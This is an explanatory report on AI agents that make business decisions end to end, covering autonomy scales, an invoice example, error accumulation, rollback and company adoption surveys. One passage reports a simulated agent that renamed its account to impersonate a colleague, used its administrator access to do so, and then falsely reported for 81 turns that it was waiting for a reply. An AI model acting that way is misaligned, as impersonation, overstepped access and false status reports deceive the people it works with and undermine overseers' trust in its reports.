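# AI Agents That Make Decisions in Large Companies: How They Work, How Far They Have Spread and Who Oversees Them

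## What does it mean for an AI agent to decide end to end?

An AI agent is software that plans several steps toward a goal and carries them out by operating other software. Companies now use agents in software development, customer service, sales and finance. Most of the AI that offices adopted in the early 2020s drafted, summarised or recommended, and an employee then made the decision. An agent can instead decide a case end to end, which means that it receives the case, judges it and completes it, and people are involved only in exceptions or later checks.

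### From language model to agent

Nearly every such system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given an invoice and a question about it, the model produces an answer in words. On its own, it cannot open the accounts or move money. Many office products use the model only to produce text. In these assistive tools, the software drafts, answers or recommends, and a person decides and acts. The advisory firm Gartner (2025) describes such assistants as dependent on human input.

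Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other software that the model can trigger. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines a tool call as a response that makes a tool run. An agent might make one tool call to read a supplier's record and another to issue a payment. The result of each call goes back into the model, which uses it to choose the next call. This loop runs until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

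Beyond that, there is little agreement on what "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition and compared the wordings of two leading developers. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, requires that the model direct its own process and its own use of tools. A system that pays matching invoices through a fixed series of steps fits OpenAI's wording because it works independently, but it fails Anthropic's because it does not choose its steps. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions mix up what a model can do with how the system around it works. The term "agentic AI" is even looser. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves it for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex job, while vendors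 apply it to almost anything.

A workflow is the ordered series of steps in a business process, such as receiving an invoice, matching it to the order, approving it and paying it. Programmers can fix that order in advance, or an agent can choose it case by case. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, uses "workflow" only for the fixed kind. It recommends fixed steps for well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can list the steps in advance.

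Decision authority is permission to choose an outcome and put it into effect without a person's prior approval. An agent can be free to choose the steps of a task without having this authority. In a template for describing agents, the World Economic Forum (2025) lists autonomy (how far the agent can plan, decide and act independently) separately from authority (what permissions or system access it has). Decision authority requires elements of both. An agent that can log in to the payment system but must wait for a clerk's signature has access but lacks decision authority. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), defining the conditions under which agents may act is a particular difficulty in adopting them. The paper proposes a written authorisation profile for each deployment.

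### One invoice, four arrangements

In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturer has ordered 420 filters at €30 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for €12,600. The warehouse has recorded the arrival of only 400. Further down the email, the supplier's clerk mentions that the last 20 will follow next week. The manufacturer can pay everything now, pay €12,000 and hold back €600, or pay nothing until the delivery is complete.

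In the least autonomous arrangement, the AI only summarises. It condenses the email, the order and the warehouse record into a few lines, and an accounts clerk reads them, decides and makes the payment. Even this gives the AI a little influence over the decision. If the summary does not mention the missing filters, a clerk who does not open the originals will pay in full without knowing there was a choice to make.

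When the AI makes a recommendation, it proposes an action, such as paying €12,000, and gives a reason. The clerk still chooses and makes the payment, but now reviews the AI's judgement instead of forming one from the facts. Disagreeing with that judgement takes more effort than agreeing.

Next the company connects the AI to its payment software. The AI prepares a transfer of €12,000 and sends the money once the clerk presses an approval button. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve the action before it takes effect. The clerk no longer types in the transfer but still authorizes it. However, a clerk who faces two hundred of these requests a day is doing a different job from one who used to work through thirty invoices, and the less attention the clerk gives each request, the less useful the approval is as a check.

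Finally the company removes the button. The AI pays the €12,000, files a note and goes on to the next invoice, and at the end of the month an auditor checks a sample. Decision authority has now passed to the AI. The check comes after the payment instead of before it, so the company has to recover a wrong payment that it could once have stopped. Detection also becomes a matter of probability, and sampling is decent at finding repeated mistakes but poor at finding isolated ones. If the auditor draws one invoice in fifty at random, a single wrong payment has a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample. If the AI makes the same mistake on *n* invoices, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches one half at roughly 35 invoices.

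Companies can add some human oversight to this last arrangement. They can hold each payment for an hour while a clerk watches the queue and cancels anything odd. This puts a human on the loop, meaning the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. Companies can also require the agent to escalate a case (hand it to a person) when the payment is above a certain sum or the documents conflict.

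### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading how much of a decision people hand over to machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea equipment. The computer offers options at the low levels, acts if a human approves around the middle, acts and then informs the human higher up, and acts and ignores the human at the top.

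A single ladder can't properly describe a system that does all of one part of a job and none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The model measures how much of each function the machine performs, since designers can automate each to a different level. It was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The clerk with the approval button is an example of work changed in this way.

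Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, come at the matter from the other side and grade the role that remains for the user. They follow one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels:

- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan, both work, and the user can take over any part of the agent's share.
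- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment and request changes but has no direct way to take over.
- **Approver.** The agent returns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off.
- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

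The model and the tools stay the same throughout the example, which illustrates the central argument that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can sit at the bottom of the scale if its developers make it ask before every action. An agent's place on the scale does not necessarily show how much human oversight it has, because the "user" may be another AI agent. Even an agent at the approver level may not have a human in the loop.

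Laid over the invoice, the scales look roughly like this.

| Arrangement | Functions the machine performs, after Parasuraman and colleagues | The person's role, after Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI summarises | Acquiring and analysing information | Operator |
| AI recommends payment | The same, plus proposing a choice | Operator, or collaborator if the two divide the checking |
| AI pays after approval | The same, plus carrying out the payment | Approver |
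| AI pays, people sample later | All four, including the final choice | Observer, or approver for cases the agent escalates |

The last row is hard to assign to a single level. A company that lets its agent pay small invoices alone but has it escalate everything above €50,000 is running one agent at two levels. Reporting how many invoices the agent handles at each level is more informative than giving it a single level.

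### Time, steps and authority

How long an AI agent works without stopping is an imperfect measure of its autonomy, as Anthropic itself acknowledges. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A more capable model, or several agents working in parallel, may finish the same work sooner even if their permissions haven't changed. Running time also differs from task difficulty, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long a task takes a person. METR estimated that one Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, but the model's own running time may be different.

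Counting an agent's steps is not a much better test. An agent that compares three years of a supplier's invoices might make 200 tool calls, each to read a record, and then write a memo. The agent that paid for the filters might need only five calls, but the fifth transfers €12,000. Feng and colleagues describe an even clearer case, an agent with a lot of autonomy and almost no power to change anything. It runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes without supervision, but its only tool is a calculator.

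Anthropic found a similar separation when it had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are a model's rough judgements, useful mainly for comparing one kind of action with another. Still, they support the same conclusion as the calculator example: decision authority is a permission that somebody grants, and it can be found in access settings and approval rules.

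### The machines that already decided alone

Software has had decision authority over money for decades. A credit-scoring system turns an applicant's debts and payment history into a number, and a lender's software can refuse anyone below a cut-off. Fraud filters block card purchases while the customer is at the till. Trading algorithms buy and sell without a trader approving each order. Robotic process automation, which replays a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, moves invoices between back-office systems and can pay them where the rules allow. An ordinary fraud filter has more decision authority than many products now sold as AI agents.

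These systems all take a narrow input and choose from a short list of possible outputs. A fraud filter receives an amount, a place, a time and a merchant, and returns "allow", "block" or "refer". Because designers set the form of the input and the list of outputs in advance, they can run the system on past cases and measure how often it errs.

Conventional accounting software can, without human help, pay any invoice that matches the order and the warehouse record. For the filter invoice, 420 does not match 400, so the software passes the invoice to a clerk. The software can't use the remark about next week's delivery, which is written in ordinary prose halfway down an email. An agent can read the remark, check whether this supplier has kept such promises before, query the warehouse and decide to pay part of the invoice, even though nobody wrote a rule for that combination.

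Unlike earlier automation, agents can make open-ended judgements about unstructured cases, which arrive as emails, contracts or scanned letters with no fixed set of fields. They can therefore handle the exceptions that earlier automation left to people. They are also harder to test, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with an odd invoice. In the 2024 guide, Anthropic warned developers that autonomy raises costs and that errors can compound, and advised extensive testing in closed environments first.

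### Agent washing

Vendors have relabelled older products as "agents" because the word sells. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) called this "agent washing", meaning the rebranding of assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation that lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. The announcement gave no method for that count, and the market has changed in the year and a half since, so the estimate is better evidence that relabelling was common than of how many genuine vendors exist today.

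The practice continues. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, reports on an essay about marketing software by Palmer, a media professor and consultant. Palmer suggests that buyers identify real agents by asking who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns, and whom it works for. The head of the advertising industry's technical standards body endorsed the essay and said the body also sees plain software interfaces sold as agents. Palmer tested no products, so the essay does not show how many would fail.

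An AI agent chooses its own steps, while fixed automation follows steps set in advance. Whether either has the authority to decide depends on whether a person must approve its actions. A fraud filter follows fixed steps and needs no approval, while an agent that chooses how to investigate an invoice may still need a clerk's signature to pay it. Knowing that a product is an agent therefore doesn't tell a buyer whether it can act without approval.

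### Breadth and depth of adoption

Relabelling also distorts statistics on the breadth of adoption more than those on its depth. Breadth is the share of companies that use a technology at all, and surveys of it depend on what each respondent takes "agent" to mean. Depth is the share of a company's own work or decisions done with the technology. If two manufacturers each receive a million invoices a year, and one has an agent that pays 500 of them in a single office while the other's agent pays 900,000, a survey of breadth counts both as adopters. Their depth is 0.05 per cent and 90 per cent.

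In June 2025, Gartner forecast that 33 per cent of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. It also forecast that agentic AI would make at least 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from zero. The first forecast measures breadth, but across software products rather than companies, and a vendor can raise the figure by shipping a feature that no customer switches on. The second measures depth, and its starting point of zero makes sense only because it leaves out the credit scores and fraud filters already in use.

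Heavy use of an AI agent does not show how much it decides on its own. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A programmer could use it that much while approving every change or while letting it make changes without approval.

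Depth also depends on what one counts, such as the number of decisions or the amount of money. An agent that pays nine out of ten invoices may handle only a fifth of the money if those invoices are all small.

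## How does an agent carry a business process to its end?

An agent works through a process one case at a time. It receives the case, gathers records, plans, calls tools, checks the results, acts, logs what it did, and closes the case or escalates it. The invoice for 420 filters, of which only 400 have arrived, goes through all of these stages.

The supplier's email starts the run. Ordinary software opens a case, attaches the invoice and passes it to the language model with the company's instructions. The agent then gathers the purchase order, the warehouse receipt, the supplier's delivery history and any earlier payment against the same invoice number. The model uses these records to draft a plan, which might be to confirm the shortfall and pay €12,000 for the filters that have arrived.

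To call a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as the supplier's account and the amount. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. Developers can also set permissions and cost limits in the harness, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

Anthropic advises that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at every step. For a payment, this means a confirmation from the payment system, not the model's own statement that it has paid. After the payment, the agent records what it did and on what evidence, and keeps the case open for the missing filters. If the documents conflict in a way the instructions do not cover, or the agent reaches its limit on rounds or spending, the case goes to the clerk.

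*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because a check was missing. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns, without anything crashing, that it was waiting for a reply.

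### The parts around the model

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, lists eight components of an agent: the model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols, controls and logging. In supplier payments, for example, the model interprets a supplier's email and picks the next step. The instructions state company policy in ordinary language, such as paying only for delivered goods. Memory holds earlier dealings with the supplier, and tools give the agent access to live records. Protocols are shared formats for connecting these components, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools.

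Companies can put a limit in an agent's instructions or build it into the software. A model may fail to follow an instruction that forbids payments above €50,000, but a payment system that rejects larger amounts will block them. The agent could still split the payment in two, unless the limit also covers totals. IMDA recommends building limits into the software wherever possible, and adding monitoring or human review where a company has to rely on instructions.

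An agent's permissions depend on the identity it logs in with. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, so the payment log shows which agent paid and on whose behalf. It also recommends giving the agent only the access its task needs, and no more than the person who authorised it has. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner was logged in as an administrator, and probably couldn't have made the change from an ordinary account.

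Companies also decide where a person should review or approve the agent's work. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did this by scoring each type of IT request for severity, reversibility and feasibility of human review. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

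### Undoing an action

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports higher success rates when agents can return to a checkpoint and try another path. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes are reversible. For example, restoring a checkpoint does not return the €12,000 already paid to the supplier.

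To offset a step already taken, the company needs a compensating action, such as a refund request or a credit note. Database engineers developed the general method, called a saga, in the 1980s. It splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The offsetting operation is a new action with its own permissions, and it can fail too, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. For example, a supplier may refuse to return the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes classifying actions in advance by whether the company can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it can't. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of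 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether there is anything to undo. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error, tries again and pays twice. In *UndoBench*, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. In another test they cite, adding a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. But a language model generates the request afresh each time, so a key derived from its wording may differ between attempts. A key built from the invoice number should be safer.

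### Fixed steps or free choice

A company could also handle the filter invoice with a fixed workflow that calls a model at certain points. One call extracts the quantities and prices, ordinary code compares them with the order, and a second call classifies the discrepancy so that the code can pick a branch. Engineers can test each step separately, and an auditor knows the order of events in advance. But the workflow can use the supplier's remark about next week's delivery only if somebody wrote a branch for it. An agent can use the remark without such a branch, but nobody can predict which steps it will take.

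*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured part of this trade-off in 15,475 trials of four models on simulated business procedures. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure and worked through it on its own. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for a report before releasing the next. Step-by-step release raised every model's adherence to the procedure, from 76–95 per cent across the four models to 95–99 per cent.

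The freer models sometimes reached the right answer without following the procedure. On a task about vetting business customers, such runs produced 31 to 49 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for a bank, which may have to prove to a regulator that it made the checks. Releasing the steps one at a time cut the share to between 0 and 8 per cent.

The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy under step-by-step release. The losses were largest in branching procedures, where a model benefits from seeing later steps. Step-by-step release also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. The adherence figures are less impressive than they look, because Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if it called at least half of the expected tools. When they required all of the tools, two of the four models did slightly worse under step-by-step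 release. The experiment provides stronger evidence that fixed steps leave a usable record than that they make models thorough.

Fixed steps save money mainly when code replaces the model. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes systems in which a model writes the workflow once, engineers' tests validate it, and static code runs the process. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method that starts with an agent and extracts fixed workflows from its proven runs. It puts agent-run work at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), hybrid work at 1,000 to 5,000, and fixed code at zero. A company could let code pay the invoices that match and keep the agent for the exceptions.

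### What companies build

Companies that automate a whole process often have the software follow predefined, tightly controlled steps instead of letting it choose its own, according to *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 234 conference talks that practitioners gave between September 2024 and September 2025, and analysed the 138 that met its criteria. In these talks, interactive assistants had more freedom than end-to-end automation. A language model extracted the main points, three other models checked them against the transcripts, and two of the researchers reviewed the result.

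The conference speakers described starting with simple tasks and giving agents more autonomy in stages. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting tools, memory and monitoring rather than into the model's behaviour. Su and colleagues advise companies to build a control plane, a central layer that routes work, enforces policy and monitors every agent. They acknowledge that conference talks favour successes and vendors' own products. These talks also predate the current generation of models.

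Many systems divide a case among several agents. IMDA describes three arrangements: agents work in sequence, each passing its output to the next; a supervisor agent calls on specialists; or a "swarm" of agents works at the same time and hands over tasks as needed. PwC Singapore drafts internal reports with three agents, mostly in sequence. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from a client's documents, draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth and check it, but human reviewers make the decision. Dividing the work also lets a company give agents different permissions. The agent that reads suppliers' emails doesn't need access to the payment system, so a fraudulent email can do less damage.

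Each handover can also introduce an error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Teams in a flat arrangement still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, because the evidence could reach agents by another route. Sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3 per cent. The result for hierarchical teams is a concern because supervisors are common in the talks that Su and colleagues reviewed, but the researchers planted the faults, so the experiment does not measure how often they occur at work. Some practitioners limit this risk by starting with very few agents and adding another only when it measurably improves results.

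### How errors accumulate

If a case takes *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. With 20 steps and a 99 per cent chance of success at each, about 82 per cent of cases would finish without an error, and about 1,820 out of 10,000 would contain at least one. At 99.9 per cent per step, the number of flawed cases would fall to about 200.

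| Success rate per step | Flawed cases in 10,000, 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,262 | 6,415 | 9,231 |
| 99% | 490 | 1,821 | 3,950 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 198 | 488 |

To complete 99 per cent of its 20-step cases without error, a company needs a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. Shortening the process also helps. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey cited by Wang and colleagues, reports that most deployed agents run for no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

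Errors tend to follow other errors, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0 per cent of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect harder tasks, which produce more errors throughout, but an agent that has misread the warehouse record will also calculate, pay and write to the supplier on the basis of that mistake.

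Because errors cluster, the simple formula overestimates the number of flawed cases. If the software-engineering rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong. With the matching success rate of 95.2 per cent, *pⁿ* gives a 20-step run a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. The actual chance is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. The runs with errors contain more of them each, and may take more work to repair.

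An agent can also complete a case despite making an error. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of runs after a first mistake. The rate was 72 per cent in software engineering and 19 per cent in computer use, although the software agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes. Failed tests and error messages revealed the mistakes they had missed. Invoice processing provides this kind of feedback for only some errors. A payment system will reject an account number that does not exist, but it will accept €12,600 entered in place of €12,000.

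Companies can add their own checks. If each step has a 1 per cent error rate and a check catches and corrects 80 per cent of errors, the rate falls to 0.2 per cent, and the number of flawed 20-step cases in 10,000 falls from about 1,820 to about 390. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, a run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error at each step and, once it contains an error, a 5 per cent chance per step of failing permanently. About 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers from errors, compared with about 60 per cent if it has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step.

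These gains depend on the check using information that the agent lacked or ignored. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends using a second agent with a fresh context as the reviewer, because the first agent's reasoning will not influence it. This can help catch reasoning errors, but if the warehouse recorded the wrong quantity, both agents will read the same wrong number. Only a different source, such as the carrier's delivery note, will reveal the error.

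Teams of agents can fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by such teams. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a check saves a run, but it suggests that many failures could have been avoided using information already in the record.

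### Estimating the limits from a company's own records

A company can estimate some of this before it installs an agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses a public log from a multinational's purchase-to-pay process, which runs from ordering goods to paying for them. The log covers 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events of 42 kinds, such as "Record Goods Receipt" and "Remove Payment Block". The median case has five events, and the longest has 990.

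They first measured where an agent would lack precedent. They described each situation by the latest event, the type of item, the invoice-checking rule, the value of the order, and whether a person or a system had acted, which gave 668 distinct situations. They then calculated "blind mass", the share of activity for which the log holds fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of 1,000 examples, 4.6 per cent of activity fell in rare situations, but 12.5 per cent consisted of next steps that were rare for their situation. A company may therefore have many examples of a situation but few of some of the choices that people made in it.

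Their other main measure was entropy, which captures how unpredictable the next step is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of past cases in which step *i* came next. *H* is zero if the same step always follows, and two bits if four steps are equally likely. Changes to a purchase order's approval had the highest entropy of any event type, at 3.19 bits. The proposed rule escalates a decision to a person if the situation has fewer than 50 precedents, its entropy exceeds a set limit, or the sums involved are too large.

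With the limit at two bits, 72.2 per cent of steps in the full log could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6 per cent of cases could run from start to finish without one. At 1.5 bits, the shares fell to 53.3 per cent of steps and 7.1 per cent of cases. Cases are so sensitive to the limit because a few situations, such as the moment after an invoice arrives, occur in most of them. If the rule sends one of those situations to a person, nearly every case needs a person at some point.

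The same rule gives the cost of review. In simplified notation, the average cost of a case is

*C* = *c*ₐ*T* + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)*R*

where *T* is the number of decisions, *R* is the number that go to a person, and *c*ₐ and *c*ₕ are the costs of an automated and a human decision. Pal and Bhattacharya then add a penalty for each automated error.

To test the method, the researchers built a simple agent from the earliest 80 per cent of cases and ran it on the remaining 50,347. The agent, which was not a language model, either escalated the decision or chose the step that had most often come next in that situation in the past. The researchers counted a chosen step as correct if it matched what had happened, and counted every escalated decision as correct.

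| Entropy limit | Automated steps that matched | Human decisions per case | Cases with no mismatch, with human help | Cases with no mismatch and no human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

With human help, 49.6 per cent of cases finished without a mismatch at two bits. Multiplying the step probabilities together had given a prediction of 40.4 per cent. The prediction was too low because correct steps clustered, as cases on the routine path tended to stay on it.

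In the table, giving the agent more autonomy by raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.0 bits reduces human decisions by 0.76 per case. With an average of about 5.5 decisions per test case, it also adds roughly 0.4 mismatches per case. If every mismatch were a real error, the higher limit would save money only where an error costs less than about twice what the company saves by automating one decision, and a wrong payment could easily cost more than that.

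Many of the mismatches were probably not errors, though, because the log mixes decisions with things that merely happened, such as "Vendor creates debit memo", which is up to the supplier. An agent that fails to guess whether the goods or the invoice will arrive first has not made a bad decision. The 16.1 per cent is therefore a poor forecast of how well a language model would do the same job. Such a model could also read the emails and contracts behind each case, which might make some of the unpredictable steps easy to predict. Pal and Bhattacharya expect richer information to make the lack of precedent worse, since fewer past cases will match on every detail. That is a serious problem for an agent that works from a frequency table, but probably a smaller one for an agent that can reason from a written policy.

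## How many large companies use agents?

In 2026 surveys, the share of large companies with AI agents ranged from 24 to 62 per cent. Much of the variation comes from whom the surveyors asked and what they counted as an agent. The best-documented figure comes from a yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 40 per cent of large companies were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, a stage beyond experiments and pilots.

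### McKinsey's count

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Thirty-six per cent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The questionnaire defined an agent as an AI system that was built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model), could take real-world actions and was capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". This definition excludes chatbots and fixed workflows, but respondents had to judge whether their company's systems met it.

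| Stage of agent use | Over $1 billion, 2025 | Over $1 billion, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Not using agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The share of large companies using agents at any stage rose by only 3 points, from 70 to 73 per cent, while the share scaling them rose by 13 points. Most of the year's growth therefore seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents and began scaling them. The figures for smaller companies barely changed.

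With 595 respondents from large companies, the 40 per cent figure has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. Other errors are harder to estimate. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too many respondents from one country but not for having too many AI enthusiasts. The percentages are also shares of respondents rather than of companies. Among the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs and answered a question about its effects on them, 44 per cent held C-level posts, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. Such executives may know their company's plans better than its daily practice.

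The shares for individual business functions are much lower than 40 per cent, partly because they cover companies of all sizes. The highest is 12 per cent, for IT. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, lists the others:

| Business function | Respondents scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
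| Service operations; product or service development | 9% each |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance; strategy and corporate finance; supply chain | 5% each |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

These shares suggest that companies scaling agents were doing so in roughly three business functions on average. If the two size groups are weighted by their number of respondents, about 29 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents somewhere in their company. The shares for the eleven functions add up to 84 per cent, and dividing 84 by 29 gives about three. The estimate ignores McKinsey's country weights, but it suggests that most of these companies had no agents at scale in most of the business.

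Technology, media and telecommunications companies were the most likely to be scaling agents. Technology companies stood out for using them in software engineering. Retailers and makers of consumer goods most often used agents in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers used them in supply chains and on the production line. The industry figures are less reliable than the overall ones because some of the groups are small. Only 44 respondents worked in insurance, so a single answer changes that industry's result by more than 2 percentage points.

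### KPMG's higher figure

The accounting and advisory firm KPMG reports a higher share for large American companies. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, 62 per cent of organisations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents, up from 53 per cent a quarter earlier. That wording would include a company with only a prototype, but KPMG describes the same 62 per cent simply as deployment elsewhere on the page.

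The previous quarter's results help to show what the total contains. For KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 204 business leaders answered in April and May, all at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The 53 per cent was a sum of three answers:

- 29 per cent were scaling agents across several functions.
- 18 per cent were coordinating several agents across workflows.
- 6 per cent were developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

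Another 35 per cent were piloting agents, but KPMG left them out of the total. Including them would have made it 88 per cent. The 62 per cent probably leaves out pilots too, since KPMG compares it directly with the 53 per cent, so "testing" is probably just loose wording. But the total may still include some companies that are building a multi-agent system and have not yet started using it.

The 9-point rise is weak evidence of growth. If the third-quarter sample was about as large as the one before, chance alone could produce that difference. KPMG's longer series also swings more than real deployment plausibly could. The share was 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 42 per cent in the third and 26 per cent in the fourth. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) attributes part of that fall to business leaders adopting stricter definitions of an agent. That may be right, but the reported share then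 doubled to 55 per cent within a quarter, and companies are unlikely to have removed their agents in the autumn and reinstalled them by spring.

Adoption also varies widely between industries. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) includes a separate survey of 100 leaders in asset management and private equity. Only 19 per cent of those firms were deploying agents, while 52 per cent were piloting them. Adoption outside the United States is close to the American level. In KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers 20 countries, 32 per cent of companies were deploying and scaling agents, and another 27 per cent were coordinating several.

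### What government surveys count

Official American statistics cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many companies use agents. They are still useful as a check because they come from a representative sample of businesses, including those with no interest in AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share had reached 24.6 per cent by late September.

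Most American businesses are small, and AI use rises steeply with size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison plotted the Census results by number of employees, averaging six surveys at a time. His chart shows that 40.7 per cent of businesses with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5 per cent of those with 100 to 249.

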